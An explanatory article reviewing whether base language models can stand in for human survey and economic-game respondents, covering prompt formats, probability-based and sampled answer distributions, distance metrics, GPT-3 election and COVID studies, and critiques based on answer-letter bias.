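# Whether base language models faithfully simulate human survey and game responses

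## How a base model is made to answer a survey or play a game

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every word, or part of a word, that could come next. Since the early 2020s, social scientists have been trying out these models in place of human participants. They describe a person, ask a survey question or explain the rules of an economic game, and treat the text the model produces as that person's answer. A group of these simulated respondents is often called a silicon sample. The method is appealing because a national survey is expensive and takes weeks, while a model can complete thousands of questionnaires overnight. It is much harder to establish whether those questionnaires can be used to learn anything about people.

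Developers train assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude first to predict text and then to be helpful. A base model has had only the first training. Some researchers consider it a better stand-in for the public, because its training text came from a vast number of people and no later training has pushed its output towards politeness or helpfulness. Others hold that its survey answers mostly reflect the layout of the question, that assistants predict survey results better when asked directly for the percentages, or that no model is much use for this until it is trained on real human answers. Judging between these views requires knowing how researchers get a survey answer from a text predictor and what counts as a good one.

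### Pretraining and post-training

In pretraining, a model predicts the next token in a text an enormous number of times. Tokens are short words or pieces of longer ones. Software feeds the model a run of tokens and looks up the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is the negative log-likelihood, −ln p, which is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, 4.6 for 0.01, and infinite for zero. An optimisation procedure then shifts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the penalty. Nothing in this process rewards good behaviour. If the text is a furious letter to a local newspaper, the model gets a low penalty by giving furious words a high probability.

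Developers now train base models in phases. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, lists pretraining proper, a "midtraining" phase and an extension to longer documents. The base model is the result of all three phases.

Post-training starts from the base model. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the previous generation of the same family, describes three steps. The first is supervised finetuning, which is what "instruction tuning" usually means. The model still learns to predict tokens, but the text now consists of requests followed by good replies. One of the OLMo 2 mixtures held 939,104 prompts. The second step, preference tuning, uses pairs of replies to the same request, one marked as better, and raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one. In the third, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards,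 the model generates answers to problems that a program can check, and training makes the answers that pass more likely. These steps use much less data than pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo 3 recipe for the first two steps, reports 2.1 million examples for finetuning and 150,000 pairs for preference tuning, including user chats, instruction-following exercises and mathematics problems.

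Developers can make several post-trained models from one base model. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses an Olmo 3 base model from which the developers made a "Think" version for explicit reasoning, an "Instruct" version for conversation, and a third version trained with reinforcement learning without finetuning first. To learn how post-training changes survey answers, researchers compare a matched pair, meaning a base model and a post-trained model made from it. For a few model families, the developers have also released the checkpoints in between, so researchers can look for the training step that introduced a change.

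If a base model is given only the request "Write a short complaint about rising rents", a likely continuation is a second assignment, such as "Use at least two statistics", because in ordinary text such sentences tend to appear in lists of exercises. The post-trained version writes the complaint, because it was finetuned on requests followed by replies that carry them out.

### A question written as a document

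A researcher who wants an answer from a base model has to write the beginning of a document in which somebody's answer comes next. The usual format looks like an exam paper. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, call this way of prompting the de facto standard. With an invented question it looks like this:

```
Question: How worried are you about your household's finances?
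A. Not at all worried
B. Not very worried
C. Somewhat worried
D. Very worried
Answer:
```

The prompt ends where the answer would go, and the most likely next token is ideally one of the four answer letters. To simulate a particular kind of person, the researcher puts a persona prompt above the question, with details such as age, party and home state.

The document can also be an interview, as in *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026), which leaves out the answer options. Its prompt has a labelled interviewer's line asking about the household's financial situation, then ends with the participant's label and a colon. For a Democratic respondent, the prompt includes an earlier exchange in which the participant, asked about politics, replies "I am a Democrat." The post-trained model in each pair instead gets an instruction to simulate the answer of a person with this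 attribute and return only the answer. The prompts therefore differ in wording, which could in principle explain some of the difference between the two models.

Games work the same way. In the Ultimatum Game one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects; after a rejection neither gets anything. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, wrote the responder's decision as a short scenario with a gap at the end. Condensed, it runs:

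```
Mr. Wagner has 10 dollars to divide. He keeps 6 and offers
Ms. Huang 4. If she rejects the offer, both go home with nothing.
Answer: Ms. Huang decides to
```

Varying the surnames and titles produced many different simulated participants, and varying the sum produced the experimental conditions. Most of the models tested had already been instruction-tuned, but a base model can also complete this format. Games with many rounds need a longer prompt. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) include the rules and the whole history of offers and messages, then end with an unfinished JSON record, `{"decision": "`, so that the next words are almost certain to be a decision. They also swapped the two models' prompt formats to check that the format was not causing their results.

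### Three ways to get a distribution of answers

A survey result is a set of percentages, so one answer from one run is of little use. The quickest way to a full set is to read it off the next-token probabilities without generating any text. Suppose that after "Answer:" the model gives A a probability of 0.06, B 0.12, C 0.24 and D 0.18. These add up to 0.60. The other 0.40 has gone to tokens that answer nothing, such as a line break. Dividing each figure by 0.60 (renormalising) yields 10, 20, 40 and 30 per cent. In general, with $p_i$ for the probability of label $i$,

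$$P(i) = \frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j}.$$

There is a particular idea behind treating these numbers as a population. The prompt does not settle who is answering, so a good predictor has to spread its probability over everyone who might be. If 40 per cent of the people who could have written this document would have put C, then 0.40 is the right figure for C. (People who write documents are not a random sample of the public, so this can go wrong even for a perfect predictor.)

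First-token probabilities take little compute and have no sampling noise, but they are reliable only when the model puts most of its probability on the labels. When the total is tiny, renormalising amplifies any noise in it. Shapira and colleagues dropped every pair in which either model put less than 80 per cent, on average, on the decision words in that game. When they replaced the record fragment at the end of the prompt with a plain "Answer:", the share that their base models gave to decision words fell from about 90 per cent to under 10. Aher and colleagues call this share the validity rate, and suggest rewording a prompt until the rate is close to 1 before looking at any results, so that nobody tunes the wording towards a desired finding.

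The labels also have to be short and distinct. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) covers about 300 airports, whose three-letter codes can each take several tokens, so a single distribution would take 300 to 900 passes through the model. Companies that sell access to models often report probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, which can leave an answer option with no reported probability. The model's choice of letter also has to reflect the option beside it, but many models favour "A" whatever option it labels.

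On World Values Survey questions, *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) finds that first-token probabilities closely track the answers a model writes when it is sampled repeatedly. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, compared eight procedures over 32 million simulated answers and advise against using token probabilities. Their advice may not extend to base models, because all the models they tested had been through instruction tuning or reasoning training. Such models may open with a phrase like "My answer is", in which case the first token carries no answer.

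The second way is to have the model write many answers and then sort them. A computer draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature leaves these probabilities unchanged at 1 and flattens them at higher values. Grief-Albert and colleagues drew 100 free-text answers per question and had a second language model, the judge, assign each to an answer option or mark it as unusable. Base models often answer and then write the interviewer's next question, so the researchers instructed the judge to go by the opening words. This method requires the model to write something recognisable as a participant's reply, and between 79 and 87 per cent of the answers were usable, depending on the model.

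The sorting introduces its own errors. The judge and a human annotator agreed on 74 per cent of the 200 answers they both classified. Dropping the unusable answers may also bias the result if people with one opinion tend to express it more vaguely than people with another.

Taking more draws from the model reduces chance variation but does not correct a difference between the model and humans. Hou and Wang (2026), in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, work out a case in which 45 per cent of humans would say yes and the model says yes 50 per cent of the time. A nominal 95 per cent confidence interval from 100 draws contains the human figure 81.4 per cent of the time. With 1,000 draws, that falls to 10.9 per cent, because the interval is narrower but still centred near the model's 50 per cent.

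The third way is to ask the model outright for the percentage choosing each option. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) gives the example of a four-option question about trust in vaccines, which the model answers with a list such as [0.7, 0.2, 0.05, 0.05]. The researchers ask three times and average the results. A post-trained model can follow the instruction directly. For a base model, Grief-Albert and colleagues write a sentence announcing the estimated distribution of a group's answers, start a list at option A, and let the model fill in the numbers. They average over several attempts because the completions vary. This method requires the model to have some knowledge about the population that it can express in numbers, but not to sound like a member of that population. It yields no individual answers to inspect.

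These methods can give very different results, even with the same model. The airport study asked Llama-3.3-70B, a post-trained model, the same question about departures from Indianapolis in both ways. Its single choices were concentrated on very few destinations, while its stated percentages were spread widely. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) describes a hybrid method, in which a model is prompted to write thirty answers at once as a string of digits, which are then counted. Grief-Albert and colleagues call answering as many individuals "emulation" and stating the percentages "estimation", and they argue that base models suit emulation and post-trained models suit estimation.

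### Measuring the distance from human answers

Suppose that when real people answer the question about household finances, 10 per cent choose A, 20 per cent B, 40 per cent C and 30 per cent D. The table shows how three sets of predictions score against these percentages.

| | A, B, C, D (per cent) | TVD | Wasserstein distance | Normalised entropy | Mean negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
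| Humans | 10, 20, 40, 30 | 0 | 0 | 0.92 | 1.28 |
| Uniform guess | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.39 |
| Peaked model | 0, 0, 90, 10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.23 | infinite |
| Ends swapped | 30, 20, 40, 10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 1.50 |

Total variation distance (TVD) is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\text{TVD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |H(i) - M(i)|,$$

where $H$ is the human distribution and $M$ the model's. The uniform guess misses by 15, 5, 15 and 5 points, which makes 40, and half of that is 0.20. The halving is there because every misplaced point would otherwise count twice, once where it is missing and once where it is surplus. The peaked model misses by 10, 20, 50 and 20 points, so its TVD is 0.50. It picks the most common answer correctly and still does far worse than a guess made in complete ignorance of the question. This is why a study needs the uniform baseline next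 to its results.

TVD takes no notice of the order of the options. Wasserstein distance does, by comparing running totals:

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\left|\sum_{j\le i}\big(H(j)-M(j)\big)\right|,$$

with $k$ the number of options. The human totals after A, B and C are 10, 30 and 70 per cent, and the uniform ones are 25, 50 and 75. The gaps are 15, 20 and 5, giving 0.40. One can read this as the average number of steps along the scale by which respondents would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For the peaked model the gaps are 10, 30 and 20, hence 0.60. The last row of the table shows why it is worth having both measures. Exchanging the figures for "not at all worried" and "very worried" costs no more in TVD than the uniform guess does, but those people are three steps from where they should be, and the Wasserstein distance goes up to 0.60.

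Entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, measures how spread out the answers are. Here it is divided by its maximum, $\ln k$, so 1 means the answers are perfectly even and 0 means they are unanimous. It is good for detecting a model whose simulated respondents agree with each other too much. It does not measure whether the spread is in the right place, so the row with the ends swapped has exactly the same entropy as the human answers.

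Negative log-likelihood, which is used in pretraining, can also measure how well a model predicts survey answers. It is the average, across human respondents, of −ln of the probability the model gave to the answer each person chose. Even a perfect model of this population scores 1.28, because people disagree and their individual answers can't be predicted from the question alone. The measure penalises false certainty so heavily that the peaked model scores infinity, because it gave zero probability to answers that 30 per cent of people chose. Moving two percentage points from C, one to A and one to B, lowers its score to 2.12, which is still much worse than the uniform guess.

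Sampling noise also affects these scores. Even a perfect simulator of this population would have a TVD of about 0.07 on average if it gave only 100 answers, so small differences between models at 100 answers per question may be due to chance unless the scores are averaged over many questions.

### Four meanings of "faithful"

Everything in the table concerns matching a population's percentages on one question, which is also what researchers test most. Hou and Wang reviewed 27 reports that compare model output with human data. Of these, 23 look at such percentages, 19 at differences between groups, 6 at individual answers and only 5 at how answers relate to one another, with some reports counted in more than one category. A model that matches the percentages may still fail any of the other tests.

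In an example from the same review, 30 per cent of one group and 70 per cent of another group of equal size agree with a statement. A model that gives 50 per cent for both gets the national figure exactly right but misses the 40-point gap between the groups. Grief-Albert and colleagues test for this directly. They compute the TVD between each pair of six demographic groups, once for humans and once for the model, then check whether the pairs that are far apart among humans are also far apart in the model's answers, and whether the gaps are the right size. A model can rank the gaps correctly while making all of them too small or too large.

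Asking a model each question separately can also lose the correlations between answers. Suppose the same half of the public says yes to each of two questions. A model with no record of its earlier reply can give 50 per cent on both while the correlation drops from 1 to 0. Persona prompts restore some of the correlation, since a simulated Republican will tend to give Republican answers throughout, but consistent differences between Republicans are lost unless the prompt includes earlier answers. Percentages that the model states for each question separately contain no information about correlations. Losing these correlations can distort regressions run on simulated data. Hou and Wang cite work by Bisbee and colleagues on American election survey questions in which the simulated averages were fairly close to the human ones, but 48 per cent of the regression coefficients differed significantly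 from those from the human data.

Predicting what one particular person will say is a different task again, and doing it better can mean matching the population less well. If each real respondent in the worried households example is paired with one simulated answer drawn from the true distribution, 30 per cent of the pairs will match (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.09). If the answers come from the peaked model, which represents the population less accurately, 39 per cent will match, because that model gives the most common answer more often.

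Models that match the distribution of human responses well do not always predict individuals well. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) ranked 20 models on games, personality questionnaires and related tasks. Centaur-70B, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, came second at matching distributions and eighteenth at predicting individuals. Claude Opus 4.6 came ninth at matching distributions and third at predicting individuals. The leading general-purpose models reproduced only 53 to 70 per cent of the human standard deviation, compared with 93 per cent for Centaur. In their multi-round games, Shapira and colleagues also score single decisions, correlating the model's probability of acceptance with what each player did, so a high score does not guarantee that the overall acceptance rate is right.

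People don't always answer the same question the same way twice, so a model should not be expected to predict individuals' answers perfectly. Hou and Wang report that when Park and colleagues repeated survey questions with their American participants, people gave the same answer only 79.5 per cent of the time.

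## The view that base models hold a usable record of human attitudes

Supporters of base models argue that a model can keep its penalty low during pretraining only by matching how often people say each thing in each kind of context. If they are right, a base model already contains something like an opinion survey, and the researcher has to write a prompt that brings out the right part of it.

### From prediction error to a mixture of authors

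Suppose that a great many documents contain the words "All in all, the new tax is", and that 60 per cent of them go on with "fair" and 40 per cent with "unfair". A model that gives "fair" a probability of q has an average penalty of −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q). At q = 0.9 that comes to 0.98. At q = 0.6 it is 0.67, and no other value of q gives a lower figure. So the penalty favours the real split over a heavy bet on the majority answer. In general,

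$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}\left[-\ln p_\theta(u\mid c)\right] = H(\hat p) + \mathrm{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,p_\theta),$$

where c is the text so far, u is what comes next, p̂ is the distribution in the training text and p_θ is the model's. The first term is the entropy of the text itself, which training cannot change. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only if the two distributions are identical (at q = 0.9 it is 0.31). Lowering the prediction error therefore means bringing the model closer to what people actually wrote.

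Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, add an account of what this distribution is made of:

$$p(u\mid c)=\int p(u\mid c,z)\,p(z\mid c)\,dz.$$

Here z stands for the unknown author, including the beliefs, moods and goals the text leaves unstated. The sum runs over every possible author, and each term is the chance that this author would write u, multiplied by the chance that this author is the one writing.

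A prompt works by changing the weight the model gives to different groups of writers. In a made-up case, half the people who write about their votes are liberals and half are conservatives, and 90 per cent of the liberals and 10 per cent of the conservatives name the Democrat. Without further information, the model should give the Democrat a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Now the prompt opens with a sentence about going to church every Sunday, which doesn't mention politics. If conservatives write such sentences three times as often as liberals, then by Bayes' rule the weights become 0.25 for liberals and 0.75 for conservatives, and the Democrat's probability falls to 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3.

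A short persona prompt fits many different people, so one run may produce a mother of two and the next a woman without children. Kang and colleagues do not count this as an error, because each run has drawn a different person who fits the description. To keep questioning the mother, a researcher has to mention her children in the prompt. Kang and colleagues also suggest starting from a long life story, or backstory, which fits far fewer people.

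The derivation describes an ideal model that has finished learning, and it guarantees only that the model's output will be close to the training text. Kang and colleagues say that extending the result to people in general requires a representative corpus. The divergence is also an average over all contexts, weighted by how often they occur. If one context in a million resembles a survey question, a model could have a divergence of 0.31 on every one of them and the average would rise by only about 0.0000003. The derivation therefore gives a reason to expect a record of human attitudes in a base model, but only a comparison with human answers can show whether that record is accurate enough to use.

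### Votes and attitudes from GPT-3

In 2023 Argyle, Busby and colleagues published the first large comparison of this kind, *Out of One, Many*. They looked for what they called algorithmic fidelity, meaning that the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model mirror those in many different groups of people. They proposed four criteria. Readers should be unable to tell the model's answers from human ones (a "social science Turing test"). Readers should also be able to work out from an answer what sort of person the prompt described (backward continuity). The answer should follow naturally from the prompt in form, tone and content (forward continuity). The links between attitudes, demographics and behaviour should be the same as in human data (pattern correspondence). Argyle and colleagues set no numerical thresholds for these criteria, preferring repeated support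 across many datasets and groups.

They also had a remedy for the obvious problem that people who write online are not a cross-section of the public. A model's overall forecast of a vote V depends on the kinds of people B it has in mind:

$$P(V)=\sum_B P(V\mid B)\,P(B).$$

In silicon sampling, the researcher replaces the model's own distribution of backgrounds, P(B), with that of a representative survey by writing one prompt for each real respondent. The model then only has to supply P(V | B), the probability that a person with a given background would vote a given way.

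Argyle and colleagues used the base model Davinci, the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. They wrote a first-person description of each respondent to the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey, from up to ten answers, including race, gender, age, ideology, party, church attendance and home state. Each description ended with words such as "In 2016, I voted for". They then calculated the candidates' probabilities from the model's next-token probabilities, adding up variants such as "Trump", "donald" and "TRUMP" before renormalising.

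| Election | Republican share, GPT-3 (per cent) | Republican share, ANES (per cent) | Tetrachoric correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1 | 40.4 | 0.90 |
| 2016 | 43.2 | 47.7 | 0.92 |
| 2020 | 47.2 | 41.2 | 0.94 |

The last column compares individuals using a tetrachoric correlation, which assumes that each yes-or-no variable divides a continuous scale in two and estimates the correlation between the two scales. It is usually higher than an ordinary correlation on the same data. In most subgroups, the simulated vote matched the reported vote for around 80 or 90 per cent of individuals.

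These figures are impressive but easier to reach than they look, because the prompt included the respondent's party and ideology. A rule that everybody votes for their own party would also get most Americans right. The model did badly with people who lean towards neither party, the one group for which that rule is useless, and did worst with them in 2020. Argyle and colleagues reply that political scientists also find these voters hard to predict. The simulated shares are close to the respondents' shares in each year, but the change between years is wrong. From 2016 to 2020, Trump's share rose by 4 points in the simulation and fell by 6.5 points among the respondents. The prompts may explain part of this error, since two of the ten answers were not yet available for 2020.

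Their other main test is more relevant to surveys in general because it examines how answers to different questions are related. Using the 2016 data, they gave GPT-3 a respondent's real answers to eleven questions in an interview format and had it answer the twelfth, repeating this until each question had been the missing one. For every pair of questions, they then computed Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, once with human answers only and once with GPT-3's answer in place of the missing one. The values differed by 0.026 on average, and the simulation reproduced both the weak and the strong associations in the human data.

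This is good evidence that GPT-3 had learned which attitudes belong together, since a model that had only memorised national percentages could not have produced this result. But Cramér's V has no sign, so an association in the wrong direction would score as well as one in the right direction. The model was also given eleven real answers each time, which made the task much easier than inventing a whole consistent respondent. And the researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely answers likelier. A 60–40 split in the model's probabilities becomes roughly 64–36, so the simulation did not use quite the distribution that the training-objective argument is about.

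### Attitudes to a pandemic that had not happened

GPT-3's training text covered the 2012 and 2016 elections and included extensive commentary on who votes for whom, so it is unclear whether the model has a general record of how people think or has only read the results. Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans (2024), in *In Silico Sociology*, addressed this by asking GPT-3 about COVID-19, which emerged after the model's training text ended in October 2019. They describe the model as the original GPT-3, released before any training on human feedback. This makes it a base model, though the main text does not name the exact engine, and OpenAI later sold tuned models from the same family.

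Each prompt opened with a declaration such as "I am a strong liberal and a lifelong Democrat", a vote for Clinton or Trump, and the opinion that the other party had been a disaster for the country. Two sentences then explained that a new coronavirus had caused a pandemic and that people were arguing about an issue such as compulsory masks. The prompt ended mid-sentence with words like "I believe this is a", and GPT-3 finished the sentence. The prompts covered 49 issues in 179 wordings, each with a liberal and a conservative speaker. GPT-3 completed each prompt 500 times, for 179,000 completions in all. A second program scored each completion by whether its meaning was closer to "good idea" or to "bad idea" (or a similar pair). A simulation counted as correct if the simulated liberals and conservatives differed in the same direction as those in surveys of Americans from the pandemic.

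They did in 84 per cent of cases, compared with about half for guessing. Liberal speakers were more likely to want the vaccine, wear a mask and approve of lockdowns, while conservative speakers preferred to let people decide. This split was not obvious in 2019, because psychologists had long linked conservatism to fear of threat and contamination, and Republicans had worried more during the Ebola epidemic of 2014.

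The model got some attitudes wrong. Conservative speakers were more supportive than liberal ones of requiring proof of vaccination for flights and restaurants, the reverse of what happened, and more likely to call the virus dangerous. When the researchers had the model continue with "This is because", many of the frightened conservatives talked about a foreign bioweapon, while liberals who were not afraid mentioned their trust in science and government. The model was also incoherent on schools, as liberal speakers were more favourable both to keeping them open and to closing them.

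Because no pandemic polls existed for GPT-3 to memorise, this result is the best evidence that a base model's record of attitudes extends to new questions. However, the 84 per cent covers only the direction of the partisan gaps, not their size or the share of each party that wanted a mandate, and a survey researcher usually needs both. The speakers were also extremely partisan, which makes the direction easier to get right than it would be for the moderate majority. The same method got 35 of 37 questions right on older issues such as abortion and gun control, for which the training text contained plenty of relevant argument.

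### Asking an assistant to play a person

Much of the later work on simulated respondents used chat models and reported stereotyped or oddly uniform answers. Kang's (2026) Berkeley dissertation, *User Simulation via Language Models*, attributes much of this to the choice of model and prompt. In Kang's account, researchers instructed an assistant to play a person, then blamed language models in general for the result. A base model, by contrast, has absorbed a "mixture of voices" from the many people who wrote its training text. A published list gives five problems with simulation: too little diversity, bias, sycophancy, errors no human would make, and poor generalisation. Kang and colleagues go further by attributing the first four to post-training and saying that base models do not share them. For bias, this is hard to reconcile with their own remark that pretraining text has biases of its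 own.

In their tests, a model gets the start of a real conversation and has to produce what the human said next. The conversations come from Reddit threads, two collections of chats between people and AI assistants (WildChat and LMSYS-Chat), and two sets of dialogues, one about booking restaurants and finding attractions (MultiWOZ) and one about planning trips (DialOp). In each matched pair, the base model gets the transcript, ending with the speaker's label, while the post-trained model gets the transcript plus an instruction to continue as the user. Every model wrote eight replies per conversation. The table shows three of the pairs on Reddit.

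| Model | Perplexity of human replies | Perplexity of own replies | MAUVE | Distinct replies out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 13.2 | 19.3 | 0.97 | 6.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, post-trained | 23.2 | 6.9 | 0.69 | 4.8 |
| Mistral-24B, base | 10.7 | 17.2 | 0.97 | 6.2 |
| Mistral-24B, post-trained | 13.4 | 10.4 | 0.90 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, base | 13.3 | 21.2 | 0.96 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, post-trained | 86.0 | 3.3 | 0.78 | 3.3 |

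Perplexity is e raised to the average negative log-likelihood per token. A perplexity of 13 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens. In all six pairs with full results, and on all five sets of conversations, human replies had a lower perplexity under the base model than under the post-trained model. The gap is very large for Qwen3-14B. After post-training, the model assigns very low probability to what people write on Reddit, while its own replies are almost predictable.

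A model that had captured the human distribution exactly would assign the same perplexity to human replies and its own. Kang and colleagues describe their base models as close to this, but the measured gaps are larger than that description suggests. On Reddit, the base models' own replies have about 1.2 to 1.6 times the perplexity of the human ones. On WildChat, the Mistral base model's own replies have a perplexity of 9.0, against 3.6 for the human ones. The post-trained Mistral model comes closer to equal perplexity on Reddit than its base version does. The base models appear to scatter their replies more widely than people do, which is the opposite of the assistants' error.

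MAUVE sorts human and model replies into clusters by meaning and measures how far the two sets fall into the same clusters. A score of 1 means no detectable difference. Base models score clearly higher than post-trained models on Reddit, but they score only 0.62 to 0.71 on MultiWOZ, where both post-trained Qwen2.5 models score slightly higher than their base versions.

The test of dialogue patterns, also on MultiWOZ, labels each turn by what it does, such as requesting something or giving information, and compares the frequency of three-turn sequences. On a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means nothing in common, Qwen3-14B's base version scores 0.33 and its post-trained version 0.39. Llama's scores are 0.35 and 0.41. The order reverses for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 pair (0.325 and 0.321) and for the smaller Qwen2.5 pair. The labelling program agreed exactly with the human labels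 on 88.6 per cent of turns, so differences in the third decimal place are weak evidence.

In the travel dialogues, each traveller has a private list of wishes. When the assistant opens one conversation with "Hi, how are you doing today?", the human and the base model both say they are fine and thank it. The post-trained model answers that it is in town for the day and would like COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. An annotating model counted an average of 2.8 to 6.6 wishes in the post-trained models' turns, against 0.9 for humans and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models. Some of this gap is an artefact, since post-trained models copy the wording of the list and the annotator detects copies more easily than paraphrases. But the example suggests that a simulated respondent given a persona prompt might treat every detail in it as something to act out.

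The last column of the table is the Vendi score, which estimates how many of the eight replies are distinct. The base model's replies are more varied in every pair. It is unknown whether they vary as much as human replies would, because each conversation has only one human reply.

All these comparisons change the model and the prompt together, so they don't show how well an assistant would do with a bare transcript. They also somewhat favour base models, because those models are trained to predict the next words of web text, and some of the Reddit threads may well have been in the training data. Predicting conversation is also different from predicting opinion, and none of the five sets contains a survey question.

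Kang and colleagues concede that base models wander off topic and lose track of what a speaker wanted. Their remedy is a "tandem" in which a base model writes several candidate replies and a post-trained model picks one without altering it. In their study of dialogue patterns, the tandem with a Mistral base model had the best score of any simulator on three-turn sequences, 0.28, and on Reddit it kept 5.4 distinct replies out of eight. Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025), who include four of the researchers behind the GPT-3 study, are more cautious still. *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* compares base and post-trained versions of six open models as simulated respondents and finds neither kind consistently better. Base models may reflect a fuller range of views, but they can be harder to steer into a given role.

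### People who write and people who fill in forms

Silicon sampling corrects for having too many young men or too few churchgoers in the training text, but it cannot correct for differences between the people in a group who write and those who don't. Suppose a fifth of retired farmers post about politics, and 70 per cent of these support some policy, compared with 40 per cent of the rest. The true figure for the group is 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 40 = 46 per cent. A perfect predictor of text by retired farmers would give 70 per cent, and using the right number of retired farmers in the sample would not fix that error. Somebody who posts fifty times a day also contributes far more to the training text, and so has far more influence, than somebody who posts once a year. Kang and colleagues leave open which groups the mixture over- and under-represents. A further difficulty for recent base models is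 that web text now includes the output of assistants, which GPT-3's training text did not.

What people write also differs from what they would tick on a form. Somebody with no view on a tax rarely writes a post to say so, but a survey interviewer will record "don't know". Kang and colleagues make a related point about personality questionnaires. A base model's training data contains plenty of text by, say, anxious people, and a fair amount in which they describe themselves as anxious. It contains much less text showing how one self-description goes with another, such as "anxious" with "tidy". Kang and colleagues report that simulated people answer personality questions much as humans do on average, but that the correlations between their traits are too high.

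Behaviour raises a similar problem, because text records what people say about their actions. Kang and colleagues advise asking a simulated person what they have just done instead of what they will do, since people often don't carry out the intentions they state. Base models are also trained on encyclopedias, and they make fewer factual mistakes than the people they are supposed to represent, even when the prompt describes somebody who left school early.

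The form of the question also matters. In pilot runs by Kozlowski and colleagues, GPT-3 was markedly worse at predicting partisan positions on familiar issues when it chose from a fixed set of answers than when it finished a sentence in its own words. Even changing one word affected the results. Asking for a speaker's "stance" produced answers closer to the middle, while asking for an "opinion" brought out the partisan difference. Yet GPT-3 handled fixed options well in the ANES interviews, where the prompt already contained eleven questions with that person's answers. These gave the model a pattern to follow and plenty of information about the speaker, both of which are missing from the usual exam-style prompt with one question and a row of letters.

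## The view that base models' survey answers are artefacts of the question format

Critics of simulated respondents can accept that pretraining text contains a record of human attitudes and still argue that the usual exam-style prompt fails to bring it out, because the probabilities after "Answer:" depend mostly on the letters and order of the options. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues make this argument in the most detail, and add that almost no pattern remains in the answers after correcting for letters and order.

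### Twenty-five census questions

The researchers took 25 multiple-choice questions from the 2019 American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. The questions cover topics such as sex, age, schooling, health insurance, work and income, and about 3.2 million people answered them. The 43 models had between 110 million and 175 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They included base models from the GPT-2, GPT-3, Pythia and Llama families, and instruction-tuned models up to GPT-4. The researchers gave each model one question at a time, with no description of the respondent, and renormalised its first-token probabilities.

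These questions are mostly about facts, so they are an odd test of opinion, but they are a good test of whether a model's answers depend on the question. Americans split almost evenly on the question about sex, while nearly everyone answers "no" when asked about giving birth in the past 12 months. A model that has learned usable information about the population should therefore give spread-out answers to the first question and concentrated answers to the second. Instead, each base model's answers had about the same entropy on both. Entropy depended far more on the model than on the question, and rose with the logarithm of the number of parameters.

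### The preference for A

Much of this comes from the letters that label the options. Small models put most of their probability on A whatever A stands for, which makes their answers look unanimous. Larger models do this less, so their answers look more divided. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues define A-bias as the average probability a model gives the letter A over all orders of the options, minus 1/k, the probability an unbiased model would give it with k options. All the models had a substantial A-bias. It was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, and about as strong after instruction tuning as before.

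Suppose a model gives "yes" 72 per cent when yes is option A and 32 per cent when it is option B. "No" is option A in the second case and gets 68 per cent, so the letter A averages 70 per cent, an A-bias of 20 points above an even split. Averaging the two figures for "yes" gives (72 + 32)/2 = 52 per cent. A researcher who tried only one order would have reported a large majority, for yes in the first order or for no in the second.

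For more options the correction averages over every possible order:

$$\bar R(a)=\frac{1}{|\Pi|}\sum_{\pi\in\Pi}P(\text{label of }a\mid \text{options in order }\pi),$$

where a is an answer and Π is the set of orders. Four options have 24 orders and six have 720. For longer lists the researchers used at most 5,000 orders, and for OpenAI's models, which charge per query, at most 50. A cheaper scheme rotates the list so that each option appears once in each position, which takes four prompts for four options. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, a test of models' cultural values, call this the main established remedy.

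In another experiment on the smaller base models, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues shuffled the letters as well, so that B might come at the top of the list. Both letter and position affected the answers to most questions, but letter affected more of them, and the effect of position fell faster as models got larger. The researchers suspected that models favour A because so many English sentences start with it. When they replaced B with I, another common first word, the small models switched to favouring I. Using less distinctive letters, such as R, S and N, somewhat reduced the preference for particular letters but increased the preference for particular positions.

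### What is left after the correction

After averaging, the base models' normalised entropy was close to 1 on every question at every size, and the trend with size disappeared. This means the models gave nearly equal shares to all the options, whether the question was about sex or recent births.

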